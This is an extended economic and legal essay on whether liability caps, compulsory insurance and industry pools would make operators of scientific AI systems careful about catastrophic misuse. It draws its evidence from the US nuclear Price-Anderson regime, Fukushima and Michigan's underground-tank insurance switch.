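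A minimum asset requirement of 50 keeps the careless group out without affecting the careful group. An insurance requirement would have to exceed about 87 to price the careless group out. At that level the careful group must buy insurance too, and after paying the premium they have only about 46 left to lose. The precaution is then worth 2.32 to them, which is less than it costs, so they stop taking it.

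Shavell's other example favours insurance. The chance of causing 100 of harm is 10% whatever precautions people take, so nobody should take part unless they gain at least 10. Some people would gain 5 and others 15. Insurance for the full harm costs 10, which deters the first group and admits anyone in the second who can afford the premium. An asset requirement has to be 50 to deter the first group, and it also shuts out everyone in the second who owns less than that.

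An asset test for scientific AI would favour the largest technology companies and could exclude a small research organisation with excellent security. It might still be the safer choice if insurers can't tell good security from bad.

A more drastic remedy is to ban liability insurance. The Soviet Union did this, apparently because officials feared that insured people would stop being careful.

### Sharing the cost in a pool

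Five AI operators under the same $16 billion cap could form a pool like the nuclear one. Each would have a primary layer of $2 billion, and all five would owe equal retrospective premiums towards the next $14 billion, up to $2.8 billion each.

The member that caused the disaster bears its $2 billion primary layer, through a risk-based premium, and its own $2.8 billion share, so its L is $4.8 billion. It spends about $31 million on precaution, and its yearly chance of causing the harm is 0.42%, more than three times the chance when each operator insures separately for the full $16 billion. If the premium for the primary layer is flat, L is $2.8 billion, spending falls to $21 million and the chance rises to 0.71%.

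Victims have the same amount of money available in all these cases, but the source differs. In the pool, the other four members pay $11.2 billion of the $16 billion.

A larger pool weakens the incentive further. If 50 members shared the second layer, the operator at fault would bear $2.28 billion, hardly more than the uninsured poor firm would. Charging that operator a larger share than the others would restore some of the incentive. If it paid half of the second layer, L would be $9 billion and the chance of harm 0.22%.

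Pool members have a reason to police one another. If each of the five follows its own interest, it pays about $98 million a year, made up of $31 million for precaution and $67 million in expected payments for its own and the others' disasters. If each spent $55 million on precaution instead, it would pay about $75 million in total. An agreement on safety standards that required this spending would save each member about $23 million a year.

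But each member has a financial incentive to break the agreement. If one member cuts its spending back to $31 million while the other four keep to the agreement, it saves $24 million and adds only $14 million to its own expected payments. It gains $10 million a year, and the other four together lose about $33 million.

Somebody then has to find the cheating member and make it comply. Each of the four honest members would gain about $8 million a year if it did, so none would spend more than that alone, and each would rather another member paid for the inspections. Members therefore free-ride on policing as well as on precaution. A pool probably needs a body with compulsory funding and the power to inspect and penalise members before anything goes wrong.

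Trout expects this problem among AI developers, who can cut corners on safety while their competitors bear most of the losses. They also share a reputation, because a disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them. He suggests that making the industry collectively liable would make the problem visible but might not solve it.

He adds a problem that would exist even if every company put the public first. Suppose five well-meaning operators independently judge whether a new capability is safe to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A pool gives the other four a financial reason to review the fifth company's decision, which they would otherwise learn about only after it was made.

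### Whether to operate at all

The total risk depends not only on how much care operators take but also on the activity level, which is economists' term for how many systems are running and how many people use them.

An operator runs its system if its own benefit exceeds the cost of precaution plus its expected payments. In the example, that total is $98 million a year with full liability, $75 million under the $16 billion cap and $34 million for the uninsured firm with $2 billion. The true yearly cost in the same three cases, including harm that nobody compensates, is $98 million, $118 million and $514 million.

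If a system earns its owner $90 million a year but costs society $118 million, the owner would shut it down under full liability but keep it running under the cap. The cap works as a subsidy of about $42.5 million a year, which is the expected harm above the $16 billion cap. Victims bear that harm unless the government later compensates them.

There may be good reason to subsidise scientific AI. A system that helps to find new drugs benefits many people who never pay the operator, and Trout gives such wider benefits as one reason to keep premiums affordable. But a research grant could provide the subsidy without reducing what the operator loses when someone misuses the system, so the argument doesn't specifically favour a cap.

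Premiums can also discourage excessive activity, even if the insurer knows little about the operator's precautions. If every new customer adds some risk of misuse, a premium that rises with the number of customers, unlike a fixed yearly fee, makes the operator consider whether each one is worth having. Shavell noted in 1986 that safety rules also fail to discourage excessive activity when the operator pays nothing for the harm that remains after it has followed them.

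Shavell argued in 2005 that financial responsibility requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's own customers bear the harm, because informed customers will pay less for a dangerous product, an influence that strangers don't have. If somebody uses an AI system to design a poison, the victims are mostly strangers to the operator, so the case for making the operator pay is stronger than when the system gives a paying customer a wrong answer.

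None of this works unless the operator is liable. An insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if courts hold that the criminal alone is responsible for misuse, L is zero and the premium won't reflect the risk of misuse. Weil and Arnold (2025) made the general point in comments to a California working group on AI, whose draft report had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

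### Overconfidence, rivalry and rescue

The model assumes that operators know the risk, but many probably underestimate it. An operator that believes the risk is a tenth of its true size behaves as if L were a tenth as large. With the full $50 billion at stake, it spends $32 million on precaution instead of $78 million, and the chance of harm is 0.4%, ten times what it should be.

Trout gives several reasons to expect this. People tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, and managers often leave before a rare disaster is likely to happen. Start-up founders are unusually optimistic. Competition may also favor the companies that most underestimate the danger, since they are likely to move fastest.

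Insurance can correct an operator's overconfidence because the premium is a definite yearly bill, and even an operator that doesn't expect a disaster will take precautions to lower it. This changes the earlier result for rich firms. If the overconfident firm must buy $16 billion of cover from an insurer that judges the risk correctly, it spends $55 million on safety and the chance of harm falls from 0.4% to 0.125%, despite the cap. But if the law lets it cover the same $16 billion from its own resources, it pays no premium and behaves as if it had $1.6 billion at stake, and the chance rises to 1.25%.

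An operator's incentive to take precautions depends more on how much each precaution lowers its premium than on how large the premium is. An insurer that charges everyone too much may drive out worthwhile operators, but those that stay will take the right precautions if each one lowers the premium by the right amount. This is somewhat encouraging for a new risk, because an insurer may be able to judge that strict customer checks halve the danger before anyone can say how large the danger is.

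Insurers make mistakes too. Trout puts some trust in the regulation of insurers, such as the European requirement that they hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability. That standard covers losses that happen about once in 200 years. A 0.125% chance is one in 800, so the rule may not require an insurer to hold capital against a single policy of this kind. Underwriters can also gain by selling policies now and leaving the losses to their successors.

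Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which bankruptcy costs a firm's owners their future profits as well as its present assets. If the $2 billion firm expects profits worth another $10 billion, it has $12 billion to lose. It then spends $50 million on precaution and the chance of harm is 0.17%, which makes it far more careful than its $2 billion in assets alone would make it. The effect reverses if the firm is more afraid of running out of money than of being sued, because precaution uses up cash that it needs to survive. Many AI start-ups may be in that position. Insurance can remove the fear of bankruptcy that kept a profitable firm careful.

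Another problem is that safety research is expensive and competitors can often copy the results. Fair premiums alone don't solve this, since a company still pays for research that helps its rivals. An insurer that covers all the companies could pay for the research itself and recover the cost through fewer claims from every customer.

Lastly, operators may expect the government to rescue them. An operator that faces a $16 billion liability but expects the government to pay half will act as if L were $8 billion, which doubles the chance of harm to 0.25%. Economists call this charity hazard. Besides bailing the company out, a government can lend to it on easy terms, give it contracts or pay for the emergency response. Compulsory insurance reduces the problem up to the insured amount, because the money to pay victims is already there and a bankruptcy is less likely.

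Public compensation paid to victims for harm above a cap hardly changes the operator's behaviour, because the cap has already relieved the operator of liability for that harm.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

Trout's 2025 article combines these influences. He starts from how careful firms are without insurance, given everything that distorts their choices. The worse those distortions are, the more an insurer could improve firms' care. If the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard, he calls the gain a net regulatory effect.

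How accurately an insurer must price precautions depends on how much the firm has at stake. Suppose again that the firm must insure for $16 billion and owes nothing beyond that, but each precaution lowers the premium by only part of what it truly saves. Compulsory cover makes the uninsured firm with $2 billion at stake more careful if the premium passes on more than 12.5% of the true saving. The threshold is 31% for the overconfident rich firm, which acts as if it had $5 billion at stake, and 75% for the firm with $12 billion at stake, including future profits. The premium cannot increase care at a firm that judges its risk correctly and would lose $16 billion or more without the scheme.

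Supporters of "regulation by insurance" think insurers, using price and other tools, will often control risks better than governments do. In an article published by the Cato Institute, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that government regulators have no general advantage in gathering information and are not paid for performance. An insurer, by contrast, loses its own money when it misjudges a customer.

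The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are the best-known doubters. They think most of what insurers do only limits the extra carelessness that insurance causes. In the example, an insurer that passes on exactly an eighth of each saving might inspect the poor firm regularly and reward it for improvements, but the chance of harm would still be 1%, the same as with no insurance. Inspections and discounts are therefore weak evidence that insurance has made anyone safer.

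Abraham and Schwarcz also point to obstacles that Trout accepts as real in many markets. Competing insurers underprice risks to win customers. They hesitate to fund safety research that other insurers can use, and customers who dislike strict rules can switch to a more lenient insurer. In 2024 Trout claimed that none of these obstacles would apply to catastrophic AI risks. He argued that the sums are so large that insurers would have to combine, which would remove competition, and that customers could not leave because the cover would be compulsory.

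I find only part of this persuasive. A single insurer would gain from research that makes all its customers safer. But if customers cannot leave, they have no way to punish an insurer that inspects badly or charges too much. Trout acknowledged the danger of monopoly and suggested regulating premiums or encouraging a mutual insurer. By 2025 he was saying that the net effect depends on the risk, the customer, the insurer and the market.

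Some critics think insurers may increase risk. Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that each insurer gains in the short run from safer customers, but insurers as a group need risk to stay in business. In their example, five careful operators on risk-based premiums would pay $100 million a year in total, while five careless ones on flat premiums would pay $1.6 billion. If profit is a fixed share of premiums, the industry earns more from the careless operators. Other scholars dispute that insurers behave this way, and competition should normally prevent it. The worry is therefore most serious under a monopoly, which is the market structure Trout favours for safety research.

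Insurers may also find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm. An operator's expected payment depends on the chance of harm and the chance that a victim can prove the operator responsible. If lawyers halve the chance of proof, the operator acts as if L were half as large. At $16 billion, that doubles the chance of harm to 0.25%. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) base their doubts in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* on experience with cyber insurance. Trout cites their finding that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help firms hide damaging information, which reduces liability but increases the risk of harm.

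He proposes making liability clear and strict so that there is less to argue about. This helps with disputes over whether the operator was careless, but less with misuse, where the operator could still deny that its system contributed anything the attacker couldn't have found elsewhere. Records of what customers asked would often settle that question, but an operator that expects to be sued may prefer not to keep them. An insurer that wants to prevent harm would insist on good records, while one that mainly wants to win lawsuits might not.

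### Does care stop responding above a high cap?

Trout wrote in 2024 that spending on safety against rare catastrophes is probably inelastic, meaning that it responds little to higher liability. If so, a cap much above about $200 billion would mainly reduce activity without making anyone more careful. He gave no data or calculation for the $200 billion figure.

If the possible harm in the model is larger, say $1 trillion, an operator with a $200 billion liability cap and enough assets to pay it spends $106 million a year on precaution, and the chance of harm is 0.01%. With full liability and enough assets to cover it, the operator spends $138 million a year, and the chance of harm falls to 0.002%.

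Trout is right that spending rises by only 30% when liability rises fivefold, but an increase of that size can still greatly reduce the risk. Here, an extra $32 million of precaution cuts the chance of harm by four-fifths, which lowers expected harm from $100 million to $20 million a year.

The claim would hold if useful precautions ran out. If precautions beyond the first $100 million did no good, every liability above about $148 billion would produce the same level of care. This could well happen with misuse. An operator that has vetted its customers, secured the model and set up good monitoring may be able to reduce the risk further only by serving fewer people or withholding some of the model's abilities. Trout would count that as lower activity. The law should encourage lower activity if the expected harm from those customers or abilities exceeds their benefits.

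Few companies are wealthy enough to respond to a $1 trillion liability cap. A firm worth $30 billion has no more to lose under that cap than under a $200 billion one, unless someone insures it for the difference. In 2025 Trout estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Above that amount, an operator's care depends on its own wealth and its estimate of the danger, and no insurer charges a premium that would correct the estimate if it is too low.

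## What the nuclear record shows since 1957

American reactors have operated under some version of the Price-Anderson Act for almost seventy years, long enough to test parts of the theory behind it. Their history is good evidence of how insurers price reactor coverage and handle small claims, and of what made operators start policing one another. It offers little evidence about catastrophes, because no American accident has used up a site's primary insurance layer or triggered a retrospective premium.

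### Sixty years of claims

Between 1957 and the end of 2018, the nuclear insurers handled 243 alleged incidents and paid out about $522 million. The total, which the American Nuclear Society also cites, includes claims on policies that suppliers and others bought voluntarily. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report written by consultants for the NRC, gave Congress a full account. American Nuclear Insurers supplied much of the material on insurance, so the judgements about which claims had merit are largely the insurers' own.

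The insurers spent about $371 million of this money, or 71%, on investigating and fighting claims, and ten class actions accounted for $291 million of that. The NRC reports that the insurers spent almost two and a half dollars on expenses for every dollar of compensation. Excluding Three Mile Island and one other large group of settlements, the ratio is nearly 15 to 1.

Typical claimants were workers, or neighbours who blamed an illness or a fall in property values on routine releases within the legal limits. The insurers think the money spent on legal bills went towards exposing claims with no basis in law or science. They may be right, but a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other, so the figures would look much the same if some people had real injuries and couldn't prove the cause.

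Under the nuclear policies, the insurer's legal costs count against the policy limit, so a long dispute leaves less money for victims. Disputes over whether a scientific AI system contributed to an attack could use up an operator's cover in the same way.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, is the only major nuclear accident to have led to liability claims in the United States. A reactor's core partly melted, but very little radioactivity was released. Insurance staff arrived the next day, opened a local office on 31 March, advertised in the newspapers and began paying the living expenses of families who had left. They paid almost $12,000 on the first day and had advanced money to 2,400 people by 2 April. About $1.2 million went to 3,170 claimants for evacuation costs, an average of roughly $380 each, and 636 people received $92,000 for lost wages.

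The larger claims took longer to settle. In September 1981 the insurers agreed to pay $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. Other cases continued into the 1990s, and the total reached about $71 million, well within the primary layer. The system can get small sums to evacuees within days, but nobody has tested whether it could do the same for hundreds of thousands of people, or how well a court would ration money after a disaster that exceeded the cap.

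The absence of such a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. American reactors have accumulated more than 4,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). With no disaster in 4,000 reactor-years, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible chance at about 3 in 4,000, or one in 1,300, per reactor-year. At that upper limit, 95 reactors would average one disaster about every 14 years.

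In risk analyses that the NRC collected for its report, operators estimated the chance of their costliest accidents at between one in 135,000 and one in 1.5 million per reactor-year. The claims record is consistent with those estimates, but it would also be consistent with a risk of one in 1,350, a hundred times the highest estimate.

### How the insurers price a reactor

The insurers have seen too few losses to calculate a premium from statistics, so they rely on judgement. They consider a reactor's type, use, size, containment, location and operating history, including its radioactive releases and its record with the regulator. They compare that history with the performance of every other reactor they insure, then add a charge or give a credit.

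A plant's size and location usually affect its premium most. The operator cannot change either after building the plant, which means that much of the difference between premiums gives it no reason to run the plant more carefully, though the difference may influence where a company builds. In 2019 the average premium for $450 million of cover was $987,000 at a site with one reactor, $1.5 million with two and $1.9 million with three. Each extra reactor adds less to the premium than the first because all the reactors on a site share one policy limit.

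The part of the premium that depends on an operator's care is based mainly on inspections. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers visits the plants and gives each an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. Drawing on work by John Gudgel, a nuclear insurance researcher, he reports that these ratings correlate with the NRC's assessments and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private.

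This correlation is useful evidence that the insurers can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one. But the insurers use the regulator's findings when they set the premium, which produces some of the correlation, so it doesn't show that they know anything the regulator doesn't.

The insurers put about 75% of each standard premium into a reserve, which they hold for ten years and use only for claims and the cost of handling them. They then refund part of it, depending on the whole industry's losses. Policyholders got back 92% of the reserve premiums they had paid in 2008, but only 21.5% of those from 1989. From 1957 to 2008, they recovered 62%.

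Refunds reward the industry for having few claims, but they give an individual operator little reward for preventing one. A one-reactor site paying the average premium contributes a little under 1% of the industry's total premiums, which were $112.6 million in 2017. If its carelessness led to a $10 million claim, its refund would fall by only about $90,000, and the other policyholders would bear nearly all the rest. The insurers could still raise its premium after such a claim.

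A large refund also shrinks the value of a discount. Suppose better training lowered that site's premium by 20%, or $197,000 a year. The refund for 2008 returned about 70% of the whole standard premium. If each operator's refund is proportional to what it paid in, the lower premium would also reduce the refund, and the operator would save only about $59,000 a year, ignoring interest. This is very little compared with the cost of running a nuclear plant.

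The reserve may also protect the insurers. Reserve premiums for 2009 to 2017 alone came to $640 million, more than the $450 million limit that then applied to one site. If most of that money was still in the reserve, a single accident that used up a policy might have cost the insurers little of their own capital. They would have less to lose from a bad inspection than the size of the policy suggests, though a second large claim would put their own capital at risk.

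The primary premium varies with a plant's location and record, but what operators pay for the second layer does not vary with risk. In 2019 every reactor paid the same $30,000 a year towards administration and the risk that a pool member might default, and each would owe the same retrospective premium after an accident. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that pooling under the cap leaves operators with no incentive to consider the financial cost of hazards peculiar to their own plants. This is too strong for the primary layer, but that layer is only about 3% of the money available for one accident, and the criticism is fair for the rest.

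#### Were the premiums accurate?

There is some evidence that the insurers judged the overall danger better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study which found that the insurers' premiums implied serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's main estimate at the time, from a 1975 study, was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers' figure was closer.

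That comparison applies to the early plants. If the rate had stayed at one in 400, more than 4,000 reactor-years would have produced roughly ten such accidents, far more than the country has had. Either plants became much safer after Three Mile Island or the insurers had been too pessimistic. Insurers usually charge extra for a risk they cannot measure, so a high premium can look like foresight when the official estimate turns out too low.

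The insurers have stayed in the market. They offered $60 million of cover in 1957, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. They raised the limit after Three Mile Island, and kept selling in the mid-1980s, when many businesses could hardly get liability insurance at any price. The share of each policy that the pool's members keep, rather than pass on to reinsurers, also rose from 31% in 1998 to 66% in 2019. Trout sees this as a sign of growing confidence.

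After inflation, the $60 million of coverage that insurers offered per site in 1957 was worth more than the $450 million they offered in 2019, even though the business had been profitable over those six decades. One member left the insurers' pool after the Fukushima accident in Japan, although the accident had cost the pool nothing.

### Policing one another

Congress created the industry's pool in 1975. In theory this gave every reactor owner a reason to worry about the safety of other owners' reactors, but the owners did not set up a serious system of mutual inspection until after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff from other companies to examine each plant. In 1980 they founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that now insures the plants themselves.

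The timing suggests that the pool did not prompt utilities to create INPO. At the time, an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for another company's accident, a small sum for an electric utility. Three Mile Island had put the whole industry's reputation at risk, which was worth far more. Congress raised the maximum retrospective premium to $63 million in 1988, more than eight years after INPO began work. Nobody can say whether charges of that size would have led utilities to create INPO without an accident.

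In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known account of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had made American plants considerably safer, mostly through peer pressure. INPO graded the plants and shared the grades at meetings of the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility had to face colleagues whose businesses he was endangering.

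Rees also showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and senior managers left. Peer pressure worked much better once a public regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

Insurance added somewhat to INPO's influence. NEIL, the reactor owners' mutual, requires the companies it insures to belong to INPO and takes INPO's assessments into account. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* notes that the nuclear industry itself set up mutuals of this kind, so a careless member costs the others money. NEIL also reinsures American Nuclear Insurers, and in 2019 it carried 27% of the exposure under each liability policy. If an accident had used up a $450 million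 policy, NEIL would have owed about $122 million.

In *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023), Gudgel presented evidence that liability and property premiums are related to key measures of nuclear safety. In his dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), he studied nuclear power, pollution and health-care cybersecurity, and concluded that insurance can improve the safety of firms working with new technologies.

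Both findings support the idea that a premium can carry information about safety. They don't show how much of the improvement came from insurance, because a plant that becomes safer for any reason should get a lower premium. After 1979, the NRC tightened its rules, INPO began inspections and operators gained experience, all in the same years.

The nuclear record suggests that scientific AI should have an inspection body from the start. The nuclear industry created one only after a comparatively harmless accident, and an AI industry's first accident might do more harm.

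### What the owner loses anyway

A reactor owner has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown whatever the liability rules, because a meltdown destroys the owner's plant. The clean-up at Three Mile Island took about twelve years and cost roughly $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs. The owner also lost the reactor and the electricity it would have sold. Property insurance can cover part of such a loss.

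American reactors are a doubtful test of how a liability cap affects safety, because any care operators have taken may have been to protect their own property more than the public.

The owner's incentive to protect the plant ends once the core has melted, because the reactor is then lost whether the containment holds or a large area becomes uninhabitable. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, expect a liability cap to also weaken the incentive to contain a disaster, and the value of the plant does not restore it. The public then depends on regulation and on the conscience of the people in the control room.

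An AI operator would have much less of this protection. If somebody used a scientific AI system to design a poison, the system would be undamaged and the operator could keep selling access to it. The operator might lose customers or its licence, but only if other people found out what happened and reacted. A reactor's owner loses money in a meltdown even if nobody investigates. A liability cap at the same level could therefore remove a larger share of what an AI operator has to lose.

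### How much the cap is worth

Economists have tried to put a price on the cap by estimating what operators would pay to insure the harm above it. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) made the first formal estimate in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*. They fitted a curve through two points, what operators paid for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, to estimate how likely accidents of every size were. They then used the curve to calculate the expected harm above the cap.

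"Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit" (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year under the old liability cap of $560 million, and at about $21 million after Congress raised the cap to roughly $7 billion in 1988.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment also titled *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, found a mistake in how the original paper read the insurance policy. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurer paid only for accidents whose total damage was between $1 million and $160 million. In fact it pays the first $160 million of any accident, however large. The premium therefore covers more accidents than they thought, and each must be less likely. With money in millions of dollars, the corrected condition is

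(expected yearly harm from accidents of $1 million to $160 million) + 160 × (yearly chance of a larger accident) = 0.28

The other condition is an 8 in 10 million chance per reactor-year of an accident of $10 billion or more. The correction reduced the estimated subsidy to $13.3 million per reactor per year for the years before 1988 and $2.3 million for the years after.

The two conditions imply very different accident rates. A premium of $0.28 million is fair if an accident that uses up the $160 million happens once in about 570 reactor-years. If every such accident did $10 billion of harm, the harm above a $7 billion cap would average about $5 million a year. If $10 billion accidents are as rare as the NRC thought, it would average only about $2,400. The published $2.3 million is much nearer the first figure, so it depends mostly on the premium and little on the experts' estimates.

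Their subsidy estimates for Canada, where the cap was C$75 million, also change little with the assumed likelihood of an accident. With a worst-case loss of C$10 billion, making the accident ten times more likely raises the estimate only from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million.

In Regulation (2002), Anthony Heyes later called both sets of estimates "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed", and noted that he had helped produce one of them. The method assumes that somebody at the insurance company knows the true risk and has priced it correctly, and Heyes argued that no such person exists.

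His own guess for the subsidy was 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the subsidy would be $39 million to $2.4 billion per reactor per year. Even the low end is far above his earlier estimate of $2.3 million, which is about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour. The article gives that earlier estimate as 2 to 3 cents, which looks like an arithmetic error and may have raised his range.

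In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy much lower, at about $600,000 per reactor per year, or less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new nuclear plant. Across 95 reactors, and without adjusting for inflation, the annual estimates for the period after 1988 come to $57 million from the budget office, about $220 million from Heyes and Liston-Heyes, and $2 billion from Dubin and Rothwell.

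Later work has not settled the matter. Ronald Horst's doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, models operators, insurers, regulators and consumers to correct earlier work on how to define and measure the subsidy. Rothwell himself changed his view. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes his later conclusion that the Act has given the industry "no direct subsidy".

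This disagreement is partly about what counts as a subsidy. The government has paid nothing to victims of accidents at large reactors, so nobody has received a direct cash subsidy. Heyes replies that he would be better off if the government paid for his car insurance, whether or not he crashed, and he is right that protection has value before anyone uses it.

Rothwell has a better argument, which is that without the Act operators would buy what insurance they could find and go bankrupt after a disaster. The published estimates compare the cap with a less realistic alternative, in which operators insure against all the harm they could cause. Compared with Rothwell's alternative, the cap relieves an operator only of losses it could have paid, and the compulsory pool may leave victims with more money than they would otherwise get.

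This second comparison is the relevant one for the operator's incentives. The cap is worth more to a rich owner than to a subsidiary whose only asset is one reactor, and an average subsidy per reactor does not show that difference.

### Has the cap made reactors less safe?

No published study appears to have isolated the cap's effect on the safety of American reactors. Heyes wrote in 2002 that there were "little or no hard empirical results" on the question, although people on both sides were sure of the answer. He and Liston-Heyes had earlier cited a 1989 paper by Dubin and Rothwell, on the adoption of reactor safety systems, as a study of how far caps weaken safety incentives, but he evidently did not think it had settled the question.

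A good study of the cap's effect on safety would be hard to do. Every commercial reactor in the United States has had a cap since 1957, so researchers have no uncapped plants there for comparison. Comparing plants before and after the cap rose from $560 million to about $7 billion would not easily isolate its effect, because the rise applied to all large reactors at once, while INPO and the NRC were also changing how plants worked. Severe accidents are so rare that a study would have to use lesser signs of trouble, such as equipment failures or unplanned shutdowns. Operators have good reason to prevent these problems whatever their liability, because these problems interrupt their income.

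The NRC accepts that government indemnity can, in theory, create moral hazard. Its report to Congress lists this as a weakness, chiefly for very large releases, but does not measure it.

A Canadian court case from the 1990s comes closest to direct evidence. The City of Toronto and others were challenging Canada's liability cap, and the economist Ralph Winter testified about an internal memo from Ontario Hydro, the utility that ran the province's reactors. He said it showed that the company had discretion over safety even under regulation, knew what extra safety cost, and looked for cheaper alternatives. This supports the assumption that nuclear operators respond to financial incentives, but it doesn't show that Ontario Hydro would have spent more on safety if the cap had been higher.

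Evidence that the cap increases the amount of nuclear power is a little stronger. In 1994 a vice-president of New Brunswick Power said the company would not have built its Point Lepreau station without Canada's cap. U.S. Vice President Dick Cheney said nobody would invest in new plants if Congress let the Act lapse. Both men wanted the protection to continue, so they had reason to exaggerate. But companies have lobbied for the cap for decades, so it is very likely worth something to them.

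Heyes adds that a company with reason to cut corners may still lack the opportunity, because regulators are watching. If the NRC's inspectors have prevented the corner-cutting that the cap encourages, the safety record reflects their work as well as the operators' incentives. An AI regulator that copied the cap without comparable inspections could get much worse results.

### Fukushima, where liability had no limit

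Japan did not cap a nuclear operator's liability. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted to some degree. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was liable for all the harm to the public but couldn't pay for it.

Japanese law required only about $1.1 billion of financial security, and the country had no pool like the American one. Two months after the accident, TEPCO accepted a government rescue. A new state-backed body would help pay victims, using contributions from Japan's nuclear utilities and up to ¥5 trillion in government bonds, then worth about $60 billion. In return, TEPCO had to cut its costs, cooperate with an independent panel investigating its management, and agree that compensation would have no upper limit.

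After the Fukushima disaster, Japan had to improvise a version of what the United States had arranged in advance. Other utilities helped pay for an accident they hadn't caused, and the government provided money that TEPCO could not raise. Victims received far more than the financial security required by law would have given them, but only because the state intervened.

Unlimited liability had not made TEPCO careful enough. The company could not have paid the damages from a disaster of this size, and as the supplier of Tokyo's electricity it could reasonably expect a rescue. Regulation did not make up for this weak incentive. In a later comparison, the NRC found that Japan's rules had not covered a total loss of power at a plant and apparently gave no guidance on tsunamis.

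Fukushima suggests that removing a liability cap achieves little by itself when the possible harm exceeds the operator's wealth and nobody has to insure the difference. But one accident cannot show that caps are harmless, because TEPCO might have been even more careless if the law had limited its liability to the $1.1 billion it had to have available.

Published totals for the damage differ because they count different things. The NRC and the American Nuclear Society both give more than $200 billion, which includes support for evacuees, decontamination outside the plant, the cost of replacing power from idle reactors, and losses of reputation. An operator would not normally owe all of this to the public. The Congressional Research Service, citing media reports, puts damages to the public alone at more than $90 billion. Exchange rates also make the figures harder to compare, since the ¥5 trillion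 in bonds would be worth only about $33 billion at 150 yen to the dollar.

The smaller total is the better comparison for an American liability cap. It is still almost twice the $47.8 billion that the American industry would owe if three reactors at one site failed together.

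## What happened when other industries changed their rules

Other industries offer better tests of insurance and liability rules than nuclear power does. Sometimes one state changes its rules while its neighbour keeps the old ones, or a new rule applies to some firms months before others. Researchers can then compare the two groups to estimate the change's effect. The most useful studies of this kind concern leaking petrol tanks, oil wells and chemical plants.

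### Michigan's petrol stations

In the late 1980s the federal government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks, most of which were petrol stations, to show that they could pay for a leak. An owner could buy at least $1 million of private insurance or join a state fund that offered similar cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds in 1988 or 1989. Such funds typically charged $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or old bare steel, and a petrol tax of about a cent a gallon covered most of the cost.

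By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used this difference to test whether risk-based premiums make owners more careful.

In 2004 one private insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10% to 20%. A station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them immediately instead of a year later. Waiting a year was worth about $2,700 to the owner, mostly in interest. The premium savings were therefore just large enough to change the decision, whereas an owner covered by a state fund did better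 by waiting.

| | Stations with a leak, per 100 a year, 1990–94 | The same, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 stations, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

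The estimated number of leaks prevented depends on how the two states are compared. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so its leak rate had more room to fall. If the rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 per 100 stations instead of 2.56. On that basis, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely because the fine for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's stations each year, and owners who removed a tank had to have the site checked. These are good reasons, but nobody has reliable figures on unreported leaks.

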